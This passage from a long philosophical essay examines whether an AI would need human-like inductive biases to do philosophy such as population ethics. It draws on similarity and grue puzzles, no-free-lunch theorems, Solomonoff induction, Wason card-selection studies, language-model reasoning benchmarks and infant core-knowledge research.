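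To make the swans more alike, we have to weight some predicates more heavily. If "white" has a weight of 10 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the swans' similarity score is 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, while the score for either swan and the duckling is still 4. But nothing in the table justifies giving the extra weight to "white". If we gave it to the predicate true of only swan A and the duckling, those two would be the most similar pair.

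Most of these predicates seem silly, so one could object that only the few that correspond to real properties should count. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines several ways of drawing that line and finds that they fail. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted "white and large" as a property if "white" and "large" are properties and something is both, but rejected "white or large". Suppose a swan is white and large, so that "white and large" is a property. "White" is logically equivalent to "white, or both white and large", which combines two properties with "or", so on Armstrong's rules "white" can't be a property after all. The same argument rules out all but one of each thing's properties, so any two things that differ have none in common.

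Blumson concludes that it is better to keep all the predicates and weight them. Weighting can do anything a ban can do, since a weight of zero removes a predicate from the count. Philosophers disagree about what the weights represent. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected what matters to people, whereas David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others. Blumson leaves the question open, but it matters to the 2013 argument because the weights resemble values only on Goodman's view.

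### Grue

We might also try to count only basic predicates, such as "white" and "male", and not those built from them. Suppose swan A is a white male, swan B is a white female, and the duckling is a brown male. Then swan B and the duckling are the least similar pair, because they match on neither predicate. Now imagine people whose language has no word for "male" but has the word "wale", which is true of white males and of females that aren't white. If we count "white" and "wale" instead, swan A and the duckling are the least similar pair. We would say that "wale" is a complicated word defined in terms of "male", but these people could define "male" in terms of "wale" just as easily.

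Goodman had used the same trick to raise a problem about prediction. Something is grue if it is green and first observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the next emeralds to be like the old ones, "green" and "grue" lead to different predictions about those first observed after the date. The mention of a date doesn't make "grue" less basic than "green", because someone who started with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

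Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. That describes what we do but doesn't explain why we started using "green". The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people must begin with some sense of what resembles what. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* quotes his argument that without such a sense, a response learned in one situation would carry over equally to every other. A child who had learned to call one animal a dog would be just as ready to call a chair a dog. Quine also suggested that natural selection had made our sense of similarity a fairly good guide, since creatures that generalized badly tended to die before reproducing.

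In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Quine's argument gives good reason to think that people have one and that evolution helped shape it. But it would have been selected for helping our ancestors find food and avoid predators, and it is much less clear that it would be a good guide in population ethics.

### No free lunch

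The eight predicates can also represent the possible answers to a question. Suppose a visitor wants to know which of the three birds hiss at people, and has seen swan A hiss. That leaves four possibilities: only A hisses, A and B do, A and the duckling do, or all three do. Swan B and the duckling each hiss in two of these. If all four are equally likely, the visitor has no more reason to expect a hiss from the other swan than from the duckling.

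David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems. A target function is the rule that gives the right answer for each case, such as which birds hiss. If all target functions are equally likely and the answers are yes or no, every learner gets half the unseen cases right on average, so even careful scientific reasoning does no better than flipping a coin.

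The theorem depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the possibility that only the two white birds hiss is ten times as likely as each of the others. After seeing swan A hiss, the visitor should be 11/13, or about 85 percent, confident that swan B hisses, and only about 15 percent confident that the duckling does.

The world is much more orderly than Wolpert's assumption implies. Swans share many traits because they share ancestors, so a trait found in one swan is likely to appear in another. *Phylogeny induction and the straight rule of homology* makes this point about biological classification in general, and adds that if properties occurred together only by chance, no method would produce knowledge.

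Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the point more precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Most sequences have no such pattern, and at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Wolpert's theorem weights all target functions equally, so it averages almost entirely over patternless noise, whereas the data people want to learn from can usually be compressed a great deal.

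Another no-free-lunch theorem doesn't need the assumption. It shows that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. So no learner succeeds at everything, but the problems a given learner fails on may never come up.

None of these theorems favors human biases in particular. A person's evolved mechanisms also get half the unseen cases right when averaged over all target functions. People do better than that because their biases suit the world they live in, but an AI could have different biases that also suit that world. Showing that an AI needs human biases, rather than just some bias, therefore requires a further argument.

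### One preference for many subjects

Even if an AI doesn't need human biases, Cosmides and Tooby's arguments suggest it might need a separate bias for each subject. The main alternative is a general preference for simple explanations, which Ray Solomonoff put in mathematical form in 1964. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program that is k bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The learner discards programs whose output conflicts with the data, then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. No computer can do this exactly, but the same method applies to any subject, including birds, grammar and planets, without special knowledge of it.

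Goldblum and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks have a rough version of this preference. They trained a network designed for recognizing images on tables of data, such as records of flight delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The network still generalized well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure it was built for. They also tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences that come from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for that sequence. Even untrained networks with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

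A learner can also find out which bias works. Goldblum and colleagues imagine choosing among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples not used in training. With more than 99 percent probability, the chosen model's error rate on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. So builders don't have to guess the right bias in advance if they have thousands of examples with known answers. In philosophy they would usually have people's verdicts instead, and matching those would show only that the model can predict what people think.

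Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how much bias to build into a model. I would put it less strongly, since the theorems explain why a learner needs some bias. But there is good evidence that one broad bias can serve many subjects, so we can't infer from these theorems that the mind is full of specialized mechanisms.

One of the replies to the 2013 comment asked whether Watanabe's problem also applies to Solomonoff induction, since the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. It does, but within limits. Someone can run a program written in one language on a machine that uses another by adding an interpreter, which is a program that translates between them. So for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

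|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities measured in the two languages. This result is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the languages but not on the data, so with enough data the choice of language usually stops mattering much.

The choice of language can matter a great deal when there is little data. Suppose that in our language the hypothesis that emeralds are green is 20 bits shorter than the hypothesis that they are grue. Then green starts out about a million times as likely. In a language designed around grue, the odds could be a million to one the other way. No emerald found before the date in grue's definition would change these odds, because both hypotheses predict the same thing until then. In other cases the disagreement fades as evidence comes in. If one hypothesis predicts each observation correctly and the other gives it a probability of one half,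 twenty observations are enough to cancel a 20-bit disadvantage.

Goldblum and colleagues' own mathematics has the same feature. Their limit on how far a model can compress a set of answers includes a constant for the language, divided by the number of examples. A constant of 1,000 bits adds a thousandth of a bit per example if there are a million examples, but 100 bits if there are ten. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so the limit would be useless with ten examples.

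This is the best reason to think that human biases might matter for philosophy. An AI would have few agreed verdicts in population ethics to learn from. If its sense of simplicity differed from ours, it could match us on all of them and then judge new cases in ways we would find bizarre, just as someone who thinks in terms of "grue" agrees with us about every emerald until the date arrives. An AI that learns our words also learns much about how we divide up the world, so training on human writing should reduce the difference, though it might not remove it.

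### Prediction and value

The 2013 comment used "values" for any weighting a learner needs to classify things. This conflates weightings that help with prediction with weightings that express what someone cares about. Experience can correct a predictive weighting. If the visitor expects white birds to hiss and then meets a dozen quiet ones, color should count for less. But a farmer who keeps birds for their looks and another who keeps them for their eggs could agree on every fact about a swan, make the same predictions about it, and still disagree about whether it is a good bird to have, and observing the swan further might not settle the disagreement.

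Some philosophers think the two can't be separated so neatly. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) argues that concepts have to merge with evaluations that depend on the occasion. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is any such thing as a natural kind. Our purposes do affect which predictions we make. A cook and a botanist classify tomatoes differently, and neither is wrong. But once we have chosen what to predict, the facts determine which weighting predicts it best, and an AI could discover that weighting without sharing our reasons for wanting the prediction.

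The distinction is harder to apply to the categories that philosophers argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that in the social sciences, people's norms and practices may partly determine what belongs to a kind, and that those practices can change in response to the classification. "Person" and "manipulation" may be like this. If so, an AI would have to know what people care about just to use these words as people do.

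But an AI can predict what people care about, just as it can predict which birds hiss, without sharing those values. A preference for simplicity might even lead it to accept the repugnant conclusion. One of the simplest theories in population ethics is that the better of two populations is the one with more total well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, have a total of two trillion. So by this theory, the second population is better. Theories that avoid this result are generally more complicated, and people accept the complication because they care about avoiding the result.

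An AI that had to work out for itself what to care about would also have to judge one supposedly final value against another. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that this seems to require some further standard. Simplicity could serve as one, but only for an AI that already cared more about having simple values than about having ours.

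## The card-selection task and whether people have a general power of reasoning

The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether people reason with one broad set of principles or many specialized ones. Psychologists have argued about this largely through a four-card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Results from the puzzle are also the main experimental support for the 2013 comment's premise that people have no domain-general rationality.

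### Four cards

Four cards on a table show D, F, 3 and 7. Every card pairs a letter on one face with a number on the reverse. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. The correct answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other can break the rule. The 7 might have a D on its back, but the 3 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate at around 10 percent, and even academic mathematicians answer correctly less than half the time.

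Now suppose that the cards stand for people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

| What the card shows | Letters and numbers | Drinking age | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | D | Beer | Yes |
| The "if" part is false | F | Soda | No |
| The "then" part is true | 3 | 25 years old | No |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | 16 years old | Yes |

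The two puzzles look logically identical, but people find the second much easier. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report typical success rates of 5 to 30 percent for rules that describe how things are, and 65 to 80 percent for rules about exchange where a violation would be cheating (*Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*). People also do badly with a rule about having orange juice whenever they have cereal, so everyday subject matter isn't enough to explain the difference.

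### Cassava root

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that people have a specialized procedure for catching cheats. Trading favors can evolve only if the traders can spot those who accept a favor without returning one. The procedure should therefore pick out anyone who has accepted a favor and anyone who hasn't returned one.

Leda Cosmides gave Harvard students a rule from an invented culture: a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit and the tattoo was the requirement for getting it. In another, men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps ate what was available there. With the first story, 75 percent of students chose the right cards, compared with 21 percent with the second. When the rule was a private deal instead of a law, the figures were 71 and 25 percent.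 Students could not have had any experience with the law or the deal, yet they did better on both than on a familiar kind of rule about which transport people take to which city.

To test whether exchange simply helps people think logically, Cosmides reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." A man with a tattoo who doesn't eat cassava root breaks this rule, but he hasn't cheated anyone. The cheat is the man who eats cassava root without a tattoo. In two experiments, 67 and 75 percent of students chose the cards that could reveal a cheat, while 4 and 0 percent chose the logically correct ones.

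This is impressive because Cosmides had predicted a mistake that people almost never make on other versions. But the students already knew from the story who was entitled to cassava root. They may have read the reversed sentence as a clumsy statement of that law and applied ordinary logic to the law, which would lead them to the same cards. The experiment therefore shows only that they weren't applying logic to the literal wording.

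### Permission

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had suggested in 1985 that people learn a "permission schema", a set of rules for any situation in which someone must meet a condition before doing something. On their view, people build the schema through general learning, from long experience of being allowed and forbidden to do things. People who use the schema check anyone who has acted and anyone who hasn't met the condition. The schema can also explain the reversed rule, because it includes the rule that a person who has met the condition may act.

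They tested the idea with a rule that had almost no content: anyone taking action A must first satisfy precondition P. Sixty-one percent of participants chose the right cards in this permission problem, compared with 19 percent in a problem about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission problem included a helpful paraphrase of the rule and the letters-and-numbers problem didn't.

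In 2010 Cosmides and colleagues tested permission rules that didn't control access to a benefit. One rule said that members of an imaginary tribe had to tie a red volcanic rock around one ankle before going out at night, and 80 percent of students checked the right cards. The figure was 52 percent when the rule was about staying home and 44 percent when it was about taking out the garbage. For the garbage rule, it was 72 percent if the story said that taking out the garbage was dangerous and the rock gave protection. Cosmides and colleagues think people have a separate system for reasoning about precautions.

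So a permission rule isn't always easy. But 44 and 52 percent are well above the usual results for descriptive rules, which suggests that permission helps somewhat. Each group also had only 25 students. In a second experiment, about paperwork in a department store, success fell from 72 to 48 percent when the rule no longer concerned a benefit. That difference would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test, but the overall decline across three versions, from 72 to 32 percent, would be.

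Their last experiment is harder for Cheng and Holyoak to explain. The rule was that a student assigned to a good high school had to live in the town whose taxes paid for it, and participants checked whether the volunteers who assigned students had broken it. The rule and the correct cards stayed the same, but the stories varied in whether the volunteers could benefit from breaking the rule, intended to break it, and could do so easily. When all three conditions were present, 64 percent of participants chose the right cards, compared with 46 percent when two were present and 26 percent when one or none was.

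Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mechanism detects cheats, not broken rules in general. A simpler explanation is that people check more carefully when they have someone to suspect, and motive, intention and opportunity are ordinary grounds for suspicion. Cosmides and colleagues object that people also readily detect accidental violations of safety rules. But danger gives people a reason to check carefully even when nobody is to blame.

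### Relevance and logical form

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argued in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task* that the results depend on how people understand the rule. People work out what the rule implies, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop once the rule seems relevant enough. The rule about D and 3 brings to mind cards with a D and a 3, so people check those. The drinking law brings to mind teenagers with beer. If this account is right, even a purely descriptive rule should be easy to test when its exceptions are easy to imagine and worth finding. Sperber and colleagues wrote problems with such rules, including one that any woman who has a child has had sex, where the exception is a virgin mother. Most participants solved that problem, though it involved no exchange.

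Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that specialized systems take over from these general processes when a problem falls within their domain. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answered that many of the easy versions don't test reasoning about "if" statements. Once people know that a cheat is someone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, they only have to pick out those who might fit the description. This objection is serious because it would mean that the easy and hard versions measure different skills, so comparing them would reveal little about how people reason.

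Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, argued that the two kinds of rule differ in logical form as well as content. The rule about D and 3 makes a claim that the participant has to test. A law that people under 18 must drink Coke imposes a requirement rather than claiming that they do drink it, so anyone with a different drink is an obvious suspect.

Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *When Falsification Strikes*, cite an experiment by Philip Beaman that varied form and content separately. Beaman recorded how many people chose the card on which the rule's "then" part is false, which people usually miss.

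| Subject of the rule | Plain wording | Worded as a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | 25% | 40% |
| Under-18s and Coke | 65% | 90% |

Wording the rule as a requirement added 15 to 25 percentage points, while changing what the rule was about added 40 to 50. So Fodor was right that form matters, but form can't explain most of the difference. Cosmides and Tooby also kept the Coke rule the same and changed one card. 64 percent of people solved the problem when the card showed someone drinking beer, but only 44 percent did when it showed someone drinking milk, although a 16-year-old with milk breaks the rule just as much. People seem to be thinking about what such a law is for. A cheat-detecting mechanism could explain that, but so could general knowledge about teenagers and alcohol.

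### A patient who missed cheats

R.M. injured his brain in a bicycle accident at 25. The accident damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and cut off his amygdala, which is important in emotion, from its main source of input. His family said he didn't realize when people were taking advantage of him. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, gave him card problems about social contracts and about precautions, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic chemicals.

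| Person | Precautions | Social contracts |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% | 39% |
| 37 people without brain damage (average) | 71% | 70% |
| R.B., with similar damage | 85% | 83% |
| B.G., with similar damage | 100% | 100% |

If people used a single permission schema for both kinds of problem, R.M. should have done badly on both. The two comparison patients had extensive damage in overlapping areas, so the amount of damage doesn't explain his difficulty either. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the case would be much stronger if someone found a patient with the opposite pattern. R.M. also had trouble understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, which might explain why he missed cheats even if he had no damage to a special mechanism for exchange.

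The case also can't show that the ability evolved. Damage to one part of the brain can leave a person unable to read but still able to speak, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that children can detect cheats by age three or four, and that the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon can too, which makes schooling an unlikely source of the ability. But children everywhere grow up among people who share, trade and complain about unfairness, so they could still have learned it.

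### Evidence for a general ability

None of this shows that people lack a general ability to reason. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Egeland raised this correlation against massive modularity, and it is among the most reliable findings in psychology. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people across a varied set of tests. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 1998 that students who solved descriptive card problems had higher college-entrance scores than those who didn't. The gap was much smaller for problems like the drinking rule. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* found that success on a social-contract problem didn't depend on general mental capacity and didn't suffer when people had to do a second task at the same time, whereas success on a problem without a social contract did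 depend on spare capacity.

These results suggest that people have both a general ability to reason, which they need for the hard versions, and some easier way of spotting cheats. Philosophical arguments are usually more like the hard versions, because they concern unfamiliar cases and their conclusions often go against what people expect.

The correlations don't prove a single reasoning mechanism exists, though. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores would also correlate if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. A mind made of modules that share parts, as Carruthers proposes, could therefore produce the same correlations.

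In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik looked for the same pattern in other animals. They found reasonable evidence of it in rodents and primates, which suggests that general intelligence is older than humans. They also argued that general intelligence could help in learning many specialized skills. Still, some abilities seem to stay separate. New Caledonian crows are excellent tool users, but *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* found no sign that they understood another crow could help them as a tool does. Evolution can clearly produce sophisticated reasoning that doesn't extend to social problems, though human intelligence might be more general than a crow's.

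If people reason with general rules, training in one subject should help in others. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues found in 1986 that an undergraduate course in logic made almost no difference on the card task. Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Reasoners Succeed in the Wason Selection Task*, found that training could discourage the usual wrong answer without necessarily leading people to the right one. Training in statistics transfers better. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett used examples from one area of life to teach people the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and the people they taught reasoned better in other areas too. People can evidently learn to apply some abstract principles widely, even if the logic of "if" is not a good example.

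### Culture, argument and inner speech

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn many distinctively human ways of thinking from one another, just as they learn reading from one another. Babies inherit a powerful general ability to learn and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Other people then teach them, often without meaning to, how to imitate, use language and understand minds. Heyes's view is controversial, especially for language, but it is plausible for philosophy. Nobody is born knowing how to look for a counterexample or separate two meanings of a word. If philosophical skill consists largely of such techniques, an AI could learn many of them from the books and arguments in which people use them.

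Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved for argument. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they describe it as a module, in the loose sense, for finding reasons that persuade others and judging the reasons others give. It works on any subject because people can argue about anything. They expect people to be biased and rather lazy when defending their own views, but more demanding when judging someone else's.

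The card task provides some of their best evidence. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 percent of students working alone solved the abstract version, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9 percent chance of finding the answer, about 40 percent of groups would have contained someone who did, so the groups did much better than they would have by adopting their best member's answer. In another experiment, Mercier and others showed people their own arguments from a few minutes earlier but presented them as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument.

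If Mercier and Sperber are right, a philosopher who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable will easily find reasons to reject it, whatever produced the reaction. Philosophy would then depend more on intuition than it appears to, and other philosophers' objections would be an essential part of its method. An AI that copied how one person reasons alone would copy the weaker part of that method. But people recognize the correct answer to the card task when someone explains it. Philosophers have debated population ethics for decades without similar agreement, so group discussion may work less well there.

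Carruthers tries to explain flexible thought without a general reasoner. He proposes that when people silently say a sentence to themselves, they also hear it in imagination, which makes it available to many modules at once. The modules produce memories, predictions and feelings, which prompt another sentence. People also learn rules for managing this cycle, such as checking for exceptions before accepting a conclusion. A long philosophical argument could come from many rounds of this process, even if no single module could process all of it.

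This account would explain why careful thought is slow and why education affects it so much, but it doesn't fully explain why a good philosopher thinks of the right next sentence. If it is correct, an AI could write out the same kind of argument step by step and still reach different conclusions, because a person's feelings and expectations help determine which idea they pursue at each step.

### Language models and the cards

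In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new card problems to people and to several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The models did not evolve to trade favors, but like people in earlier studies, they did better with realistic rules than arbitrary ones. The larger models also did better than the human participants, whose choices were barely better than chance unless they took more than 80 seconds. In their wrong answers, people tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned, while the models more often chose a card on which the "if" part was false.

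Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether beliefs affect judgments of logical validity. One invalid argument concluded that some students write essays because all students read and some people who read also write essays. People often accept this argument but usually reject one of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models had a similar bias. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that training on human language can produce such effects without any mechanism specific to humans.

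The models may have copied the mistakes in their training text, or they may have learned independently that believable conclusions are more often correct. Either way, better reasoning about familiar subjects isn't enough to show that people have an evolved mechanism for those subjects. It also doesn't show that people lack one, since people with such mechanisms might have written the training text.

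More recent models do much better on the card task, but the gap remains. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 80 rules about what someone must or must not do and 80 descriptive rules. Every model did better on the first kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering, solved all of the first kind but only 70 percent of the second. The first kind included precautions, such as nurses wearing gloves around blood, so the results don't show whether models are especially good at detecting cheats.

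*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models represent an argument's validity and its conclusion's plausibility in similar ways, and that shifting one representation affects judgments about the other. A 2026 competition tried to reduce this bias by penalizing it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the score as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences the answers. A system with 95 percent accuracy scores 95 if its content effect is 0 and 34 if it is 5. The FregeLogic system combined a language model with formal checking of the logic, which ignores what the sentences are about.

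*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and AI reasoning on less artificial problems, estimated that OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 scored in the top 5 percent of people. AI systems have also proved major mathematical conjectures, so abstract reasoning does not require an evolved human mechanism.

But philosophers need more than valid reasoning. If a valid argument leads to the repugnant conclusion, logic allows them either to accept the conclusion or to reject a premise. In the SemEval competition, letting a conclusion's plausibility affect the verdict on an argument counts as an error, as it should when judging validity. But giving that plausibility some weight when deciding what to believe is part of reflective equilibrium, and an AI would still need some source for its sense of which conclusions are implausible.

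## What infants know about objects and number

People accept without argument that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, and infants seem to expect this months before they can talk. If they do, part of our sense of what is plausible may come from specialized mechanisms that work very early in life, which would support the 2013 comment's third premise. Objects and number are the best-studied cases, and researchers have built artificial learners to test how much of this knowledge a system can acquire without those mechanisms.

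### What looking times measure

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer when something changes in an informative way. In a typical experiment, researchers repeat an event until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. They then show two new events, one ordinary and one that breaks a physical principle. If infants look longer at the event that breaks the principle, the researchers infer that the infants expected something else.

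Longer looking shows that infants can tell two events apart, but it doesn't show why one interests them more. The impossible event may be newer to them or contain more movement. Infants also sometimes look longer at a familiar event because they haven't finished taking it in. Careful researchers try to make the impossible event resemble what the infants have already been watching, so that infants who prefer novelty would look longer at the possible one.

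Adults who see two ends of a rod sticking out from behind a block assume that they belong to one rod. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether four-month-olds assume this too, and the results surprised them, according to *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024). They showed infants the partly hidden rod until the infants lost interest, then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. If the original rod had been still, infants looked equally long at both, so they seemed to have no expectation either way. If its ends had moved back and forth together, infants looked longer at the two short rods. Novelty doesn't easily explain this, since the short rods looked more like what the infants had been seeing.

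In a later version, the infants sat in a moving chair. When the rod moved with the chair, its image stayed in the same part of their visual field, but they still treated it as one object. When only the chair moved, they didn't. They were evidently responding to the rod's movement through the room rather than the movement of its image across the eye.

In a 1990 study by Alan Slater and colleagues, newborns did the opposite and looked longer at the whole rod, which suggests that infants learn to see the ends as connected. Spelke points to later work in which newborns did see one rod if it moved in rapid jumps. She thinks this is a sign that an evolutionarily old part of the brain is responsible for this perception.

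Renée Baillargeon's best-known experiment used a screen hinged to a table like a drawbridge. In the 1987 version, infants watched the screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Baillargeon then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 112 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. Four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen that movement many times. So did the three-and-a-half-month-olds who had lost interest quickly in the first part.

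In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds could do simple arithmetic. The infants saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage, then a screen that hid it, then a hand placing a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if it revealed one doll than if it revealed two. When Wynn began with two dolls and took one away, they looked longer if two remained. According to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, they also looked longer when adding one doll to another revealed three, so they seemed to expect exactly two dolls and not just more than one.

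Infants could pass this test without doing arithmetic, by keeping a mental marker for each hidden doll and noticing when there is one too few or one too many. Spelke says that older children and adults track separate objects in much the same way, which lets them see at a glance exactly how many there are, up to about three.

For larger groups, infants have only a rough sense of quantity. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with a matching number of objects when the numbers are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months, infants can tell 4 from 8. If a screen hides ten objects and five come out, infants look longer when the screen lifts to reveal ten than when it reveals five.

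### Six core systems

Spelke explains these results by core knowledge, a small set of early systems that each represent one kind of thing. She lists six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. They have several features in common:

- They work from the infant's first useful contact with the things they represent.
- They are ancient, and work in much the same way in distantly related animals.
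- They last for life, and adults have the same limits as infants.
- They operate automatically and unconsciously, whatever the person believes.
- They represent abstract properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object that nobody has touched.

Spelke thinks these features belong together because a system inherited from a remote ancestor has to be useful to all of that ancestor's descendants, wherever they live. Such a system is more likely to concern plants in general than coconuts.

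Some of the best evidence for a separate object system comes from what infants get wrong. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time, on opposite sides. When the screen was gone, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different but apparently didn't conclude that there were two objects. With two screens and a gap between them, infants did expect two objects, since a single object would have had to cross the gap in full view.

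Core systems come close to being modules in Fodor's strict sense. Disoriented adults in a bare rectangular room often say they are guessing which corner hides an object, yet they search only the corners that fit the room's shape. But six systems with such limited contents fall far short of massive modularity. Spelke places them between perception and belief and doesn't claim that they carry out explicit reasoning.

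### Chicks

By four months, an infant has spent around a thousand hours watching the world, so even a perfect experiment at that age can't rule out that the infant learned what it knows. *Origins of Knowledge* therefore turns to animals that can see and walk soon after birth. Researchers can hatch chicks in darkness and control everything they see from then on. A chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees, normally its mother, and follows it, so an experimenter can make that object a red ball, hide it and watch where the chick goes.

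Chicks do well on some of these tests and badly on others. According to *Thinking chickens*, two-day-old chicks can keep track of a completely hidden object but have trouble using the direction a ball was moving before it disappeared to work out where it will stop. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* adds that newly hatched chicks are sensitive to whether a screen could hide an object, can orient themselves by the shape of an unfamiliar enclosure, and respond to the number of objects in a group.

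The strongest evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Justin Wood, Spelke and others raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped from one place to another while out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and never saw a hidden object stay where it was. When tested, they still behaved as if hidden objects stayed put, just like chicks raised with normal objects. It is hard to see how they could have learned this from experience.

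Recognizing objects depends on experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* found that chicks raised with a solid-looking virtual object learned to recognize it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of it did not. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, researchers trained neural networks on simulated views from inside the chicks' chambers, and the networks learned to recognize objects from new angles, as the chicks had. So a fairly general learner may learn to recognize objects from very little experience, even if the expectation that objects persist is innate.

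### Objections and replications

Spelke's précis appeared with 25 commentaries. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler objected that she reads too much into where infants look. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, replies that studies of infants' reaching and of how young animals move around support the same conclusions about objects. She adds that infants' knowledge of objects is abstract but not rich, since it doesn't distinguish a duck from a shoe.

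The reaching studies are a good answer to the novelty objection, because a preference for novelty wouldn't explain where infants reach. Infants also investigate objects that have behaved strangely. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy seem to pass through a wall tended to bang the toy, while those who had seen it seem to float tended to drop it. These are sensible ways to test whether an object is solid and whether it falls.

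Some of the looking-time results are less secure. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the drawbridge experiment in 1999 without first letting the infants get used to the screen. The infants looked longer at the 180-degree swing whether or not it was possible, perhaps because it involved more movement. Baillargeon had checked for this by testing infants with no box in the way, and those infants did not look longer at the 180-degree swing.

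In 2000, the same three researchers failed to reproduce Wynn's result. In 2017, Joan Christodoulou, Andrew Lac and David Moore combined 26 samples totaling 550 infants. On average, infants looked longer at the wrong answers by about a third of a standard deviation. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore thought journals had probably favored positive results to some extent, but that this didn't explain the whole effect. So infants probably do respond as Wynn said, though the effect is modest and its cause is still uncertain.

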